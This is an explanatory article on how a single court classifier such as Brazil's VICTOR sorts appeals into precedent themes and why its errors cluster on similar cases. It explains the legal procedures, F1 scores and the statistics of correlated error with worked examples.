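# Correlated errors when one AI model sorts thousands of court cases into precedent categories

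## What are precedent categories, and what is a correlated error?

A precedent category is a legal question that a high court answers once, so that other courts can apply the answer to every case that raises it. In Brazil, where the practice is best documented, each category is numbered and called a *theme* (*tema*). The theme an appeal is sorted into largely determines what happens to it next. Court staff sort the appeals, and some courts also use software, including the Supreme Federal Court (STF), whose classifier is called VICTOR. A single program processes thousands of appeals in the same way, so when it misclassifies one, it tends to misclassify similar ones too. Errors that occur together in this way are called *correlated errors*.

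In a hypothetical case, a nurse employed by a city sues for a raise, loses in the state court and appeals to the STF, which decides constitutional questions. The file is full of phrases such as "public servant" and "equal treatment". Under the STF's Binding Precedent 37, listed in *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues, 2025), courts may not raise public servants' pay for the sake of equality unless legislation already authorises the raise. The STF therefore matches the appeal to a theme on public servants' pay and returns it to the state court, the *court of origin*, which must apply the STF's answer. The state court's judgment already agrees with that answer, so the court's president refuses the appeal and the case ends.

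No STF justice has considered the nurse's own argument. If the nurse asked only for the same pay as other staff, nothing has gone wrong. But if the city council had passed a law granting the raise and the city never paid it, the rule does not cover the case and the match was a mistake.

### Why high courts group cases

The obvious reason is the volume of cases. Brazil's courts began 2026 with 75,011,830 pending cases, according to National Council of Justice (CNJ) figures in Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). In 2025 the courts, excluding the STF, took in about 29.9 million cases and resolved about 30.8 million, according to CNJ's *Monitoramento da Estratégia Nacional do Poder Judiciário* (2026). *Morosidade é desafio para o Judiciário* (Campos, 2026) reports that the inflow of cases grew by 61% over 16 years while the number of judges grew by 18%.

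The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which has the last word on federal statutes, received a record 508,666 cases in 2025, according to its *Relatório do Presidente* (2026). That is more than 15,000 cases for each of the court's 33 justices. The law firm BMA counted 318,651 cases still pending at the end of the year.

The STF's backlog is far smaller. It fell from 150,001 cases in 2006 to 21,062 at the end of 2025, and *STF fecha 2025 com o menor volume de processos em duas décadas* (Mac Cord, 2026) attributes much of the drop to the grouping of appeals. The court still handles many cases. In the first half of 2025 it received 25,892 appeals and distributed only 7,006 to individual justices, according to STF's *Prestação Jurisdicional* (2025). The court's presidency, which screens appeals for admissibility, kept most of the others. BMA counted about 60,000 STF decisions of all kinds in the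 first half of 2026.

The other reason is equal treatment. Tinarrage and colleagues explain that before a constitutional reform in 2004, the STF's decisions had no authority over lower courts, so the same questions kept coming back and identical cases could end differently. A single answer for everyone was meant to solve both problems. It has not always reduced the number of cases, since STF cases citing the five binding precedents in their study (short rules, separate from themes) kept growing in number after the court published those precedents.

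### Themes, theses and the procedures behind them

The theme is the question, the *thesis* is the short sentence in which the court states its answer, and the *leading case* is the appeal in which the court worked that answer out. According to *GLARE* (Gregório, Castro and colleagues, 2024), a theme at the STJ is about 36 words long and an appeal is about 3,980, so whoever matches an appeal to a theme has to find about a paragraph of relevant law in a long, untidy document.

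At the STF, themes arise from *general repercussion*, the requirement that the question in every constitutional appeal matter beyond the two parties. The justices vote on whether it does, and the question gets a theme number either way. Between January and June 2025, the court registered 44 new themes and found no general repercussion in 13 of them. It also decided 26 older themes, which released more than 82,797 cases that lower courts had on hold. That is about 3,200 cases per theme, which gives some idea of how many cases one label can affect.

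The STJ's procedure, the *repetitive appeal*, dates from 2008 and depends on the number of appeals rather than the importance of the issue. When many appeals raise the same point of federal law, the court picks a few as samples, decides them, and has the lower courts apply the resulting thesis to the rest. Between August 2024 and July 2026, the STJ opened 191 themes under this procedure and decided 139.

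This division is now changing. Law 15.484 of August 2026 gives the STJ a filter called *relevance*, modelled on general repercussion. Appellants must satisfy it from 3 September 2026, according to the legal news site Migalhas. The law presumes relevance in some cases, such as criminal prosecutions and claims above 500 minimum wages. In other cases, the STJ can reject a question only by a two-thirds vote. Rulings under the filter bind lower courts. In *A relevância da questão de direito federal infraconstitucional*, a study for Brazil's Senate, Frederico (2026) expects repetitive appeals to lose their central place as a result.

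What a match does to an appeal depends on the state of the theme:

- **Suspension.** If the high court has not yet answered the question, the appeal waits. Under general repercussion the wait can last years, a problem that STF justices themselves have raised, as Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do STF sugerem priorizar julgamento de casos com repercussão geral* (2026) reports. The new relevance law caps the suspensions it allows at six months, with one possible extension of six more.
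- **Return.** If a thesis exists, an appeal that has already reached the high court goes back to the court of origin. Many appeals never travel that far, because the lower courts must themselves check for a thesis before they send an appeal up.
- **Refusal.** The president or vice-president of the court of origin ends the appeal if the judgment already agrees with the thesis. The same happens if the STF has found no general repercussion in the question. After the STJ denies relevance, Correio Braziliense (2026) explains, suspended appeals on the question fail automatically and the court of origin must block all later ones.
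- **Reconsideration.** If the judgment conflicts with the thesis, the case returns to the panel that decided it, which can change its ruling.

### Wrong matches and whom they hurt

A *false match* puts an appeal under a theme when it belongs under none, as with the nurse with the unpaid statutory raise. The nurse needed to argue a *distinction*, a reason why the case differs from the precedent in a way that matters. A false match usually deprives the appellant of an individual ruling. If the theme is still open, it instead delays the case, which hurts whoever is waiting for money, such as the citizen in a pension claim or the Treasury in a tax collection case.

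On average, an appellant gains little from an individual ruling, since the STF overturned the judgment below in 6.2% of appeals in the first half of 2025. But the rate was 23.6% for appeals that came up in the ordinary way and 2.6% for those that the court of origin had tried to block. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular kind of appellant loses by not getting an individual ruling.

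A *missed match* leaves an appeal without a theme when it belongs under one. The party whom the thesis favours waits longer and may even lose a case that others in the same position win. The error also takes up the court's time. However, someone will still read the appeal individually and may notice the theme, whereas a false match often removes that chance.

The last possibility is the *wrong theme*, where an appeal that belongs under one theme is assigned to another. Gregório and colleagues give an example of two themes that are easy to confuse. Themes 568 and 569 both concern the time limit that can extinguish a stalled tax collection case, and both cite the same article of the same statute. Theme 568 covers what stops the time limit from running, while Theme 569 covers whether it can still extinguish the case if nobody told the Treasury that a judge had suspended the case. Confusing the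 two can hurt either party, depending on how their theses differ. Misapplied themes are common enough that STF's *Repercussão Geral* (2021), a compendium of the court's rulings, has two headings for them.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers who test a classifier usually report three numbers for each theme. *Precision* is the share of the appeals placed under the theme that really belong there, so false matches lower it. *Recall* is the share of the appeals belonging to the theme that the model found, so missed matches lower it. A wrong theme counts twice, once against the recall of the right theme and once against the precision of the wrong one. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the other two:

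F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average would be 55%.

In the invented example below, each of 1,000 appeals belongs to exactly one of three themes. The model assigns a theme to 990 of them and leaves 10 without one.

| Theme | Appeals that belong | Appeals the model put there | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
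|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pay | 800 | 800 | 760 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Tax | 150 | 150 | 135 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pensions | 50 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 20% | 22% |

Pooling all the appeals gives an F1 of 91%, while averaging the three themes' scores with equal weight gives 69%. Both figures are correct, but a court that saw only the first would have little reason to suspect that the model gets four out of five pension appeals wrong.

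Even the separate scores don't show whether the model's errors have anything in common. The model missed 40 appeals on public pay, and the F1 score is 95% whether those appeals are unrelated or all come from retired public servants whose lawyers word the claim in an unusual way.

### Correlated errors

Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. If a model missorts 10% of cases and its errors are independent, it will missort both of two given cases 1% of the time. A higher rate means the errors are positively correlated. The coefficient ρ measures the strength of the correlation, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always occur together.

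Suppose two courts each decide 10,000 appeals, 1,000 from each of ten kinds of claimant, and each court makes 1,000 mistakes. The first court's mistakes are spread evenly, about 100 for each kind. The second court wrongly decides all 1,000 appeals from public servants who, like the nurse, rely on a raise already enacted, and decides every other appeal correctly. If we pick one of the ten kinds at random and draw two of its appeals, both decisions will be wrong about one time in a hundred in the first court and one time in ten in the second.

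Both courts have a 10% error rate, but a lawyer with twenty such clients would see very different results. In the first court, the lawyer would expect about two bad results and could cite the other eighteen to show that something had gone wrong. In the second, the lawyer would get twenty identical refusals, which would look like settled law. The second court's advantage is that a single correction would repair all 1,000 cases, provided that somebody finds the fault.

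Correlation and error rate are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse. A model that is wrong in 1% of cases can have strongly correlated errors if those cases are all of one kind, while a court that gets 40% of its cases wrong, roughly at random, has independent errors.

Correlated error also differs from bias against a group. The cases a model misreads may not correspond to any social group. They might be all the appeals that cite two statutes at once, or all the badly scanned ones, and the mistakes might even favour the people concerned. Bias can also exist with hardly any correlation. If a court errs in 12% of women's cases and 10% of men's, with the errors scattered within each group, it treats women worse, but knowing the result of one woman's case barely helps predict the next. The two problems overlap when the misread cases come mostly from poor or elderly claimants,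 and the harm is then concentrated on people who may be badly placed to contest it.

Random inconsistency is close to the opposite of correlation. It occurs when two identical appeals get different treatment because they reached different clerks, or the same clerk on different days. The 2004 reform aimed to remove this variation, and a single model can remove much of it. But the model is consistent even when it is wrong, so a court that replaces many clerks with one model may have the same error rate as before, with its mistakes clustered rather than scattered.

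Whether errors are correlated depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who knows that the second court misreads every claim based on an enacted raise learns nothing from seeing one more such claim fail. Given that knowledge, the errors are predictable rather than correlated. Correlation matters most for faults that nobody has yet identified.

Errors can be correlated between models as well as between the cases that one model decides. When one model fails on many similar appeals, a single misreading can affect many people. When several models fail on the same appeal, a second model would not catch the first one's mistake. A court can have either pattern without the other. If one model misreads every pension appeal and another misreads every tax appeal, each model's errors are heavily clustered, but the two never fail on the same case, so a disagreement between them would flag every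 mistake.

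## How does a court's model assign an appeal to a theme, and how often is it right?

The STF says its classifier, VICTOR, is about 90% accurate on the most common themes. Accuracy on other themes varies, and a classifier can score well overall while doing very poorly on one of them. A detailed public account of VICTOR dates from 2020, when the University of Brasília was still developing it with the court. The version it describes is now outdated, but it shows how a program can turn a long case file into a theme number.

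### How the 2020 version worked

*VICTOR* (Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues, 2020) reports that the court received about 42,000 cases every six months and that staff spent about 22,000 hours sorting them, or roughly half an hour per case. To automate part of that work, the researchers collected 45,532 appeals containing 692,966 documents and about 4.6 million pages, an average of about 100 pages per appeal.

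Most files were scans, often with stamps, stains or handwriting on them. A program used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from files that contained only images, and from files whose existing text failed a quality check. It then put the text in lower case, cut words down to their stems, removed very common words and turned each citation of a statute into a single term, such as "LEI_11419" for Law 11.419.

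The next step replaced the text with numbers. Each word got a weight that depends on how often it occurs in the appeal and how few other appeals contain it. In its simplest form, the weight is:

weight = occurrences in this appeal × log(all appeals ÷ appeals containing the word)

With natural logarithms, each occurrence of a word counts 0.69 if the word appears in half of all appeals, 2.3 if it appears in a tenth of them, and 0 if it appears in all of them. The best setup used at most 10,000 single words and excluded any that appeared in fewer than 10% of the documents.

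This method discards word order and many rare terms. It may also discard negation, since standard Portuguese lists of common words to remove include *não* ("not"). If one appeal says the city council passed a law granting the nurse's raise and another says it did not, they can end up with almost the same numbers.

The team trained the program on these numbers from appeals that already had a theme. The program didn't compare them with the wording of the themes. It had one yes/no classifier for each of the 28 most frequent themes and another for a class that held all the rest. The most accurate type of classifier, XGBoost, combines 500 small decision trees. Each tree makes up to four checks in a row, such as whether the weight of "pension" exceeds a certain value, and then moves the appeal's score slightly up or down. Later trees correct the errors that earlier ones leave.

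The final score lies between 0 and 1, and the program assigns the theme if the score is at least 0.5, whether it is 0.51 or 0.99. Because the 29 classifiers work separately, an appeal can get several themes or none.

The team trained the classifiers on 70% of the appeals, used 15% to choose the settings and kept 15% for the final test. Two features of this test limit what its results can prove:

- **The labels came from people.** Court staff sorted the documents by type, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues credit the labels in general to a team of experts. A "correct" theme is therefore one that agrees with the existing label. If the experts had regularly put one kind of appeal under the wrong theme, the model would have learned the same mistake and the test would have counted it as correct.
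- **The split was random.** The test appeals came from the same collection as the training appeals, so the scores don't tell us how the model would handle new themes or new arguments.

### Scores theme by theme

XGBoost reached a weighted F1 of 89.57% and an average F1 of 88.43% on the full dataset. The weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its number of appeals, while the average F1 counts all 29 classes equally. The two simpler methods the team tried had weighted F1 scores of 82.35% and 69.55%.

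Six of the 29 classes scored below 80%. The table shows four of them, along with two higher-scoring themes for comparison. The subjects come from *Repercussão Geral (STF)*, a list of themes kept by the state court of Santa Catarina (TJSC).

| Theme | Subject | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 232 | Compensation for people wrongly listed as bad debtors | 69.33% |
| 339 | The duty of courts to give reasons for their decisions | 74.47% |
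| 33 | Whether an emergency decree on banks' compound interest met the constitutional conditions for such decrees | 77.17% |
| 6 | The state's duty to supply expensive medicine to seriously ill people who cannot afford it | 77.84% |
| 660 | Complaints of unfair procedure that depend on how a court applied ordinary statutes | 89.00% |
| 951 | A 47.11% pay adjustment for federal civil servants | 99.54% |

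Theme 951 is probably easy because it concerns one group of workers, one percentage and one part of their pay, abbreviated PCCS. In a follow-up study of the same data, *Topic Modelling Brazilian Supreme Court Lawsuits*, Luz de Araujo and de Campos (2020) used a program that sorts words into topics without labels. When they set it to find 30 topics, "pccs" was among the four most characteristic words of one of them.

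Theme 339 has no such vocabulary. Anyone who loses a case about taxes, pensions or a bank loan can complain that the judgment gave too few reasons, and most of the file will be about the original dispute.

But a lack of distinctive words doesn't explain all the weak scores. Appeals about medicine have many distinctive words, and Theme 6 still scored below 80%. Theme 660 is about as broad as Theme 339 but scored much higher.

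The follow-up study also found a topic made up of fragments such as "ento", "ro" and "co", and attributes them to OCR errors. A classifier can therefore treat badly scanned appeals as similar even if they have nothing in common legally.

We also can't tell from the F1 score of 69.33% whether missed matches or false ones were more common. The difference matters for Themes 232 and 660. The STF has found no general repercussion in either, so a false match that nobody corrects can end an appeal that deserved a hearing.

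### The page-filter test

Experts at the court thought that most pages in a file were of little use for finding its theme, and that the informative ones were appeals, related motions, lower-court decisions, judgments and court orders. The dataset labels all other pages "Others", a class that makes up about nine in ten of the labelled pages.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested the idea by training one model only on pages of the five types and another on all the pages of the same appeals. They had to leave out appeals with no such pages, which reduced the test set to 1,486 appeals, about a fifth of its original size.

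| Class | Test appeals | F1, all pages | F1, five types only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes, weighted | 1,486 | 90.27% | 84.55% | −5.72 |
| Leftover class | 832 | 92.55% | 91.15% | −1.40 |
| Theme 800 | 115 | 97.78% | 80.40% | −17.38 |
| Theme 660 | 49 | 86.05% | 33.80% | −52.25 |
| Theme 339 | 48 | 70.89% | 49.32% | −21.57 |

The experts were wrong to consider these pages uninformative. Removing them lowered the weighted score by less than 6 points, but it lowered the score for Theme 660 by more than 52.

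We can work out roughly what happened to the 49 appeals under Theme 660, because F1 can also be written as:

F1 = 2 × correct matches ÷ (appeals that belong + appeals the model put there)

With all pages, a score of 86.05% is possible only if the model placed 37 appeals under the theme, all correctly, and missed 12. With five page types, the score fits 12 correct matches out of 22 appeals placed under the theme. The other solutions require the model to place at least 93 appeals there, almost twice the 49 that belong, which seems unlikely. So missed appeals probably rose from 12 to 37, and false matches from zero to about 10.

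The drop on Theme 660 has little effect on the weighted score because the theme makes up only 3.3% of the test set. It accounts for 1.72 of the 5.72 points lost. If every other theme had kept its score, the weighted F1 would have fallen from 90.27% to 88.55%. Someone watching only that number could easily have taken the change for ordinary variation, even though the model missed three quarters of the appeals under that theme. The overall score also stayed high because the leftover class, which contains more than half of the test appeals, hardly changed.

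Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that scores for themes with very few appeals are unreliable. In this test, Theme 895 went from 100% to 0%, but it had only two appeals. Themes 33, 406 and 793 scored 0% with both models and had three or four appeals each. Theme 660 had 49 appeals, which is still a small number, so its exact score could have been different with another sample. However, its fall from 37 correct matches to about 12 is much less likely to be due to chance.

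The test also favoured the filter, because it used page types that people had assigned, while a working system would need a program to recognise them. The team's best page classifier had a weighted F1 of 95.37% overall, but an F1 of only 62.55% on court orders. The overall score is again a poor guide, because a program that labelled every page "Others" would have a weighted F1 of 87.06% without ever finding an appeal.

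A similar pattern appears across two versions of the dataset. The medium version leaves out files whose documents nobody had sorted by type, which removes more than half of the pages but only 677 of the 45,532 appeals. XGBoost's weighted F1 was slightly higher on the medium version than on the larger one (90.72% versus 89.57%), but its score on Theme 232 was much lower (55.12% versus 69.33%). The comparison is rough because the test appeals were not exactly the same. Still, a developer choosing between the versions by weighted F1 would have picked the medium one, which did worse on the weakest theme.

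### What the STF said in 2025

Five years later, a master's student sent the STF eleven questions about VICTOR. The court's technology department answered in June 2025, and *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Coelho, 2025) includes the replies. By then VICTOR was fully in use, and the University of Brasília no longer worked on it. VICTOR suggests themes as soon as an appeal enters the court's electronic case system.

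The court gave this account of accuracy and oversight:

- **Accuracy.** It differs from theme to theme and is around 90% for the themes that receive the most appeals.
- **Rare themes.** The program automatically switches off themes that seldom come up and stops making suggestions for them.
- **Human review.** VICTOR only suggests a theme. An analyst has to check whether the appeal fits it.
- **Finding faults.** Legal specialists check the program's accuracy, and the staff who use it help to identify performance problems.
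- **Records.** The court stores the program's outputs. It can open the code for an audit if its senior management orders one.
- **Publication.** There is no public report on performance, and the reason the court gives is that the program only makes suggestions.

The 90% figure may not measure the same thing as the F1 scores from 2020, though the numbers are similar. The court didn't say whether it meant precision, recall or something else. If it meant precision, about 100 in every 1,000 suggestions would be wrong, and the figure wouldn't measure how many matches the model missed.

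It also leaves out the less common themes. Coelho points out that the court gave no accuracy figure for them and did not describe the errors that make up the other 10%. Outsiders also don't know which themes are switched off.

One reason to switch off a rare theme is that a classifier with few examples to learn from is likely to make poor suggestions. But the program then misses every appeal under that theme. It may suggest nothing, leaving the analyst to start from scratch, or, worse, it may suggest a common theme because the appeal shares enough words with it. The problem affects everyone with that kind of appeal, but an accuracy figure for the busiest themes will not reflect it.

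The court could answer many of these questions from the stored outputs. If it also keeps the theme the analyst finally chose, it can count disagreements for each theme and see whether they involve similar appeals. The count would still miss any error the analyst accepted, a problem Coelho raises by asking "Who controls the controller?"

### Tools that group cases or draft text

VICTOR sorts appeals into categories that already exist. Other court tools do different work, and F1 scores for themes don't apply to them.

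VitórIA, which the STF introduced in 2023, groups cases with similar texts. It can bring together appeals that raise the same question before anyone has created a theme for it. But a group may contain cases that use the same language and differ on the point that matters. If staff handle the group as a unit, one bad grouping affects every case in it.

MARIA at the STF and Logos at the STJ both generate text. MARIA's tasks include drafting summaries and case reports, while Logos drafts reports and helps to analyse whether an appeal is admissible. If one of these tools picks the wrong precedent, the error can appear as a fluent paragraph of legal reasoning, whereas a classifier would produce only a wrong theme number.

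In Germany, the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart developed a comparable tool, OLGA, with IBM to deal with thousands of appeals over diesel emissions. It extracts details from the files and sorts the appeals into groups defined by judges, so that a judge can handle similar ones together. These groups help one court manage its caseload, whereas a Brazilian theme comes with a high court's answer to the legal question.

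Language models of the kind behind MARIA and Logos can also classify documents. In *Arquiteturas híbridas explicáveis com modelos lineares e LLMs para classificação de peças*, Bertho (2025) compared two small language models with an older method, a classifier based on word weights, at recognising the document types in the VICTOR data. The word-weight classifier had an average F1 of about 82%, and the language models did only modestly better. Word weights therefore seem a reasonable choice for recognising document types. The result is weaker evidence about the far larger models available today, or about themes, where two appeals can use the same words to make different arguments.

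### Matching appeals to the STJ's themes

Many of the STJ's themes have few past appeals for a model to learn from. The Federal Regional Court of the 2nd Region, one of the lower courts that screen these appeals, had a search tool that looked for similar past appeals and suggested their theme. Gregório and colleagues tested this approach on 7,967 appeals that experts had sorted into 190 themes. It suggested the right theme for only about 35% of them.

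Their own method, GLARE, works from the wording of the themes and needs no training examples. It has three steps:

1. **Rate the sentences.** GLARE gives each sentence in the appeal one rating for how many other sentences it resembles and another for how well it matches the closest theme. A weighted sum of the two gives the sentence its score.
2. **Make a summary.** The 15 sentences with the highest scores stand in for the whole appeal.
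3. **Rank the themes.** A standard search formula called BM25, which rewards shared words and gives more credit for rare ones, compares the summary with every theme. The analyst gets the six best matches and chooses one.

The researchers compared GLARE with two classifiers that learn from examples, one of them the same type as VICTOR's. The table shows how often the right theme was among the six suggestions.

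| Test | GLARE | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All themes | 75.8% | 95.4% | 90.7% |
| Mostly rare themes | 72.0% | 60.6% | 29.3% |
| Themes with no training examples | 69.0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained classifiers are clearly better when they have enough examples. But they cannot suggest a theme that was missing from their training data, so they fail every time on such themes until someone retrains them. This will happen regularly in a working court, because the high courts keep adding themes. Gregório and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

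The right theme only has to appear among GLARE's six suggestions to count towards its 75.8%. Using this figure and the paper's measure of how high the right theme ranks, we can calculate that it came first in between 31% and 49% of appeals. GLARE therefore leaves much of the choice to the analyst, which may be sensible for themes as similar as 568 and 569, where a single confident suggestion could mislead.

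São Paulo's state court has worked with the University of São Paulo on a smaller tool, LegalClass, which sorts decisions into five of the STJ's themes. Its developers, Freire, de Almeida and colleagues, describe a dataset of 10,684 decisions in *Towards Automated Classification of Repetitive Themes in Brazilian Courts with LegalClass*. They weighted two- and three-word phrases, which preserve a little of the word order that VICTOR's method discarded.

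They then tried four classifiers on 12 decisions chosen by court staff. The best one, a support vector machine, got all 12 right. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time would still get all 12 right about once in 15 attempts. Four of the decisions were also easy by design, since they mentioned the theme by number.

The errors of the other classifiers are more informative. Freire and colleagues tested each of the four alone and in every possible combination, which made 15 versions and 180 answers. Only 16 were wrong, but 14 of those concerned the same decision, one of the texts that staff had marked as hard, with neither a theme number nor obvious keywords.

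The 14 failures were correlated because all the versions used the same four classifiers. Three of the four assigned the decision to the wrong theme on their own, and so did every combination that included one of those three. The support vector machine gave the right theme a probability of 62%, but the average across all four was 23%.

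## Why do one model's mistakes fall on similar cases?

A trained classifier is a fixed rule. It gives the same answer each time it is run on the same input, and it usually gives the same answer for nearly identical inputs. If it misclassifies one appeal, it will therefore probably misclassify most similar appeals too.

In the 2020 version of VICTOR, for example, each decision tree compares a few word weights with fixed values. Two appeals that get the same result on every comparison get the same score, even if they look very different to a lawyer. The nurse's appeal and an ordinary equal-pay claim could easily be such a pair, because VICTOR ignored rare terms, almost certainly including the number of one city's pay law. If nothing else in the files distinguishes the two, the model will misplace the appeal of every nurse in the same position.

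The mistakes fall on cases with similar wording, so two appeals that raise the same legal question in different words can get different answers. Even nearly identical appeals can get different answers if their scores are close to the cut-off of 0.5, since one extra mention of "pension" might move an appeal from 0.49 to 0.51. The group of misclassified appeals therefore has no sharp boundary and may not match any category a lawyer would recognise.

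### Where the clusters come from

Some cases come in clusters because large litigants reuse their texts. A union might file the same appeal for each of 2,000 nurses, changing only the names and dates. Uniform claims can be easy to sort, as VICTOR's high score on Theme 951 suggests. But if the model misreads the union's template, it misclassifies all 2,000 appeals.

Templates can also inflate test scores. Luz de Araujo and colleagues split their appeals at random and don't report how many were near-copies of each other. If twenty appeals share a template, about fourteen go into the training data and three into the final test, so the model is tested on texts nearly identical to ones it was trained on.

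Scanning faults can also cause similar errors in unrelated cases. If the scanner at one lower court blurs the print so that the OCR program reads "Lei" (law) as "Lel", VICTOR could miss every such statute citation in that court's files, because it recognises these citations by their pattern.

The model also copies the habits of the people who labelled its training data. In *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (Braz, da Silva and colleagues, 2018), four lawyers labelled 6,814 documents by type. If they shared the work equally, each lawyer's habits shaped about 1,700 labels.

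A classifier can make such a habit more uniform than it was among the staff, by applying the majority's choice to every similar case. Suppose staff wrongly put 60% of the enacted-raise appeals under the theme on public pay. A model whose scores match the staff's behaviour would give each of these appeals a score of about 0.6. Since the cut-off is 0.5, it would put all of them under the theme. If staff had made the mistake 40% of the time, the model would never make it.

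Overlapping themes can also cause similar mistakes. The STJ's Themes 568 and 569, on stalled tax collection cases, open with the same words and differ only after a colon. Because GLARE scores themes higher for shared words, the common opening adds roughly the same amount to both scores, and the order depends on a few remaining words. An appeal that belongs under Theme 568 but mentions a missing notice to the Treasury, the subject of Theme 569, could therefore rank higher under 569. If a tax office describes the facts the same way in all its appeals, their rankings will all shift in the same direction.

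A model trained on only a few examples of a rare theme may learn their wording instead of the legal question. Gregório and colleagues tried to compensate by artificially increasing the number of rare examples in the training data. This made both trained classifiers worse on the test with mostly rare themes. The share of appeals with the right theme among the six suggestions fell from 60.6% to 54.4% for logistic regression and from 29.3% to 22.4% for XGBoost, probably because repeating the same few appeals adds no new wording to learn from.

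The extreme case is a dispute that is absent from the training data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, give a formula for how often this happens by chance. If a kind of case makes up a share *s* of all cases and the training data are a random sample of *N* cases, then:

chance that the kind is missing = (1 − *s*)^*N*

VICTOR's 2020 training set had about 32,000 appeals. A kind of appeal that occurs once in 10,000 would have about a 4% chance of being absent from a set of that size. A dispute that first arises after the court has collected its data will be absent however large the dataset is.

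### How clustering changes the number of errors

To measure the effect of clustering, we have to say what is random. Once a court has a particular model and a particular set of appeals, the number of errors is fixed, even if nobody knows it. Probabilities make sense at an earlier point, before we know which model the training will produce or which kinds of appeal that model will get wrong.

Cohen and colleagues distinguish two sources of chance in training: which examples end up in the data, and the random choices the training program makes. Retraining on the same data changes only the random choices, so if the data contain no enacted-raise appeals, every retrained model is likely to fail on them.

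Suppose there are *n* appeals and each has a probability *p* of being wrong. Count each error as 1 and each correct decision as 0. The variance of a single decision, which measures how much it varies around its average, is *p*(1−*p*). If any two errors have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρ·*p*(1−*p*). The variance of the total is the sum of the *n* variances and the covariances of all *n*(*n*−1) ordered pairs:

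variance = *n*·*p*(1−*p*) + *n*(*n*−1)·ρ·*p*(1−*p*)

= *n*·*p*(1−*p*)·[1 + (*n*−1)ρ]

The expected number of errors is *n*·*p* whatever the value of ρ, but correlation makes the actual number much harder to predict.

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the *design effect*. They use it in surveys that sample people in groups, such as the patients of one clinic. Dividing *n* by it gives the *effective number*:

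effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n*−1)ρ]

The effective number of decisions is the number of independent decisions whose error rate would be as unpredictable as the model's. When ρ, the correlation between errors, is 1, the effective number is 1. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about patients, noting that measuring more than one person in a group has no advantage if everyone in it is identical.

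The table shows the results for 10,000 appeals, each with a 10% chance of error. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives the typical distance from the expected number of errors.

| ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | about 301 | about 99 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | about 949 | about 10 |

Even a correlation that looks negligible can greatly increase the variance when a group is large. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for people at the same clinical site or on the same teaching programme. In its example, with groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the variance nearly doubles. With 10,000 appeals, the same correlation would multiply the variance by about 500, because it would apply to each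 of about 50 million pairs of appeals.

The last row is easier to picture as ten kinds of appeal, with 1,000 of each. The model gets all the appeals of a given kind right or all of them wrong, and each kind independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. The average correlation over all pairs of appeals is then almost exactly 0.1, and the model in effect makes ten decisions. There is a 35% chance of no errors, a 39% chance of exactly 1,000 and a 26% chance of 2,000 or more. If errors on individual appeals were independent, 2,000 errors would be 33 standard deviations above the average, which is practically impossible.

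Adding more appeals doesn't help much, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors. If ρ is 0.1, a million appeals count as about ten independent ones.

The effective number does not apply to a random sample of decisions that a single model has already made. The model's error rate on those cases is fixed, so the sample can be used to estimate it in the usual way.

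### What a single value of ρ leaves out

The formula uses the average correlation over all pairs of appeals, and very different situations can have the same average. Consider two courts with 10,000 appeals each, a 10% chance of error per appeal and an average correlation of about 0.01:

- **Many small clusters.** The first court has 100 kinds of appeal with 100 appeals in each, and its model gets each kind entirely right or entirely wrong. The total will usually be between 700 and 1,300 errors. The chance of 2,000 or more is about 0.2%.
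- **One large cluster.** The second court has one kind with 1,000 appeals that stand or fall together, while errors in the other 9,000 are independent. It has a 90% chance of about 900 errors and a 10% chance of about 1,900.

The standard deviation is about 300 in both courts. But the second court's main risk concerns one group of appellants, and ρ doesn't identify that group or show that it exists.

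The average correlation works well in some settings. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the same formula to a panel of nine AI models, with models in place of appeals. The formula assumes that all pairs have roughly the same correlation, so Kohli also used a method without this assumption. The two methods gave effective numbers of 2.18 and 2.16, even though the correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Correlations between appeals can vary far more. Two copies of one template have a correlation near 1, while a nurse's pay claim and a bank's tax claim may have one near 0.

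The average correlation between errors also depends on which cases arrive. Suppose a model's errors are independent this year, and next year half of its 10,000 appeals are copies of a single text. The average would rise from 0 to about 0.25 without any change to the model.

The published tests of VICTOR and GLARE report error rates but not ρ. The values in the table are therefore illustrations, and outsiders can't tell which is closest to the value in a real court.

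### How human decisions compare

The alternative to one model is a group of people, who often disagree. In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define *noise* as unwanted variation in judgments and *bias* as the average error. They describe a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. Two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average. The average sentence was seven years, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of their book *Noise*.

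Hypothetical cases may exaggerate or understate the problem. Uhl, whose sentencing research was reported by the University of Cambridge, objects that such cases have little detail and judges have no real stake in them. Studies of real cases have the opposite weakness, because no two cases are identical.

Real sentences do vary between judges, though. TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses government data, compares judges within 159 US courthouses in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*. In half of the courthouses, the judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more, and in seven they were the same. TRAC notes that special circumstances might explain some of the differences.

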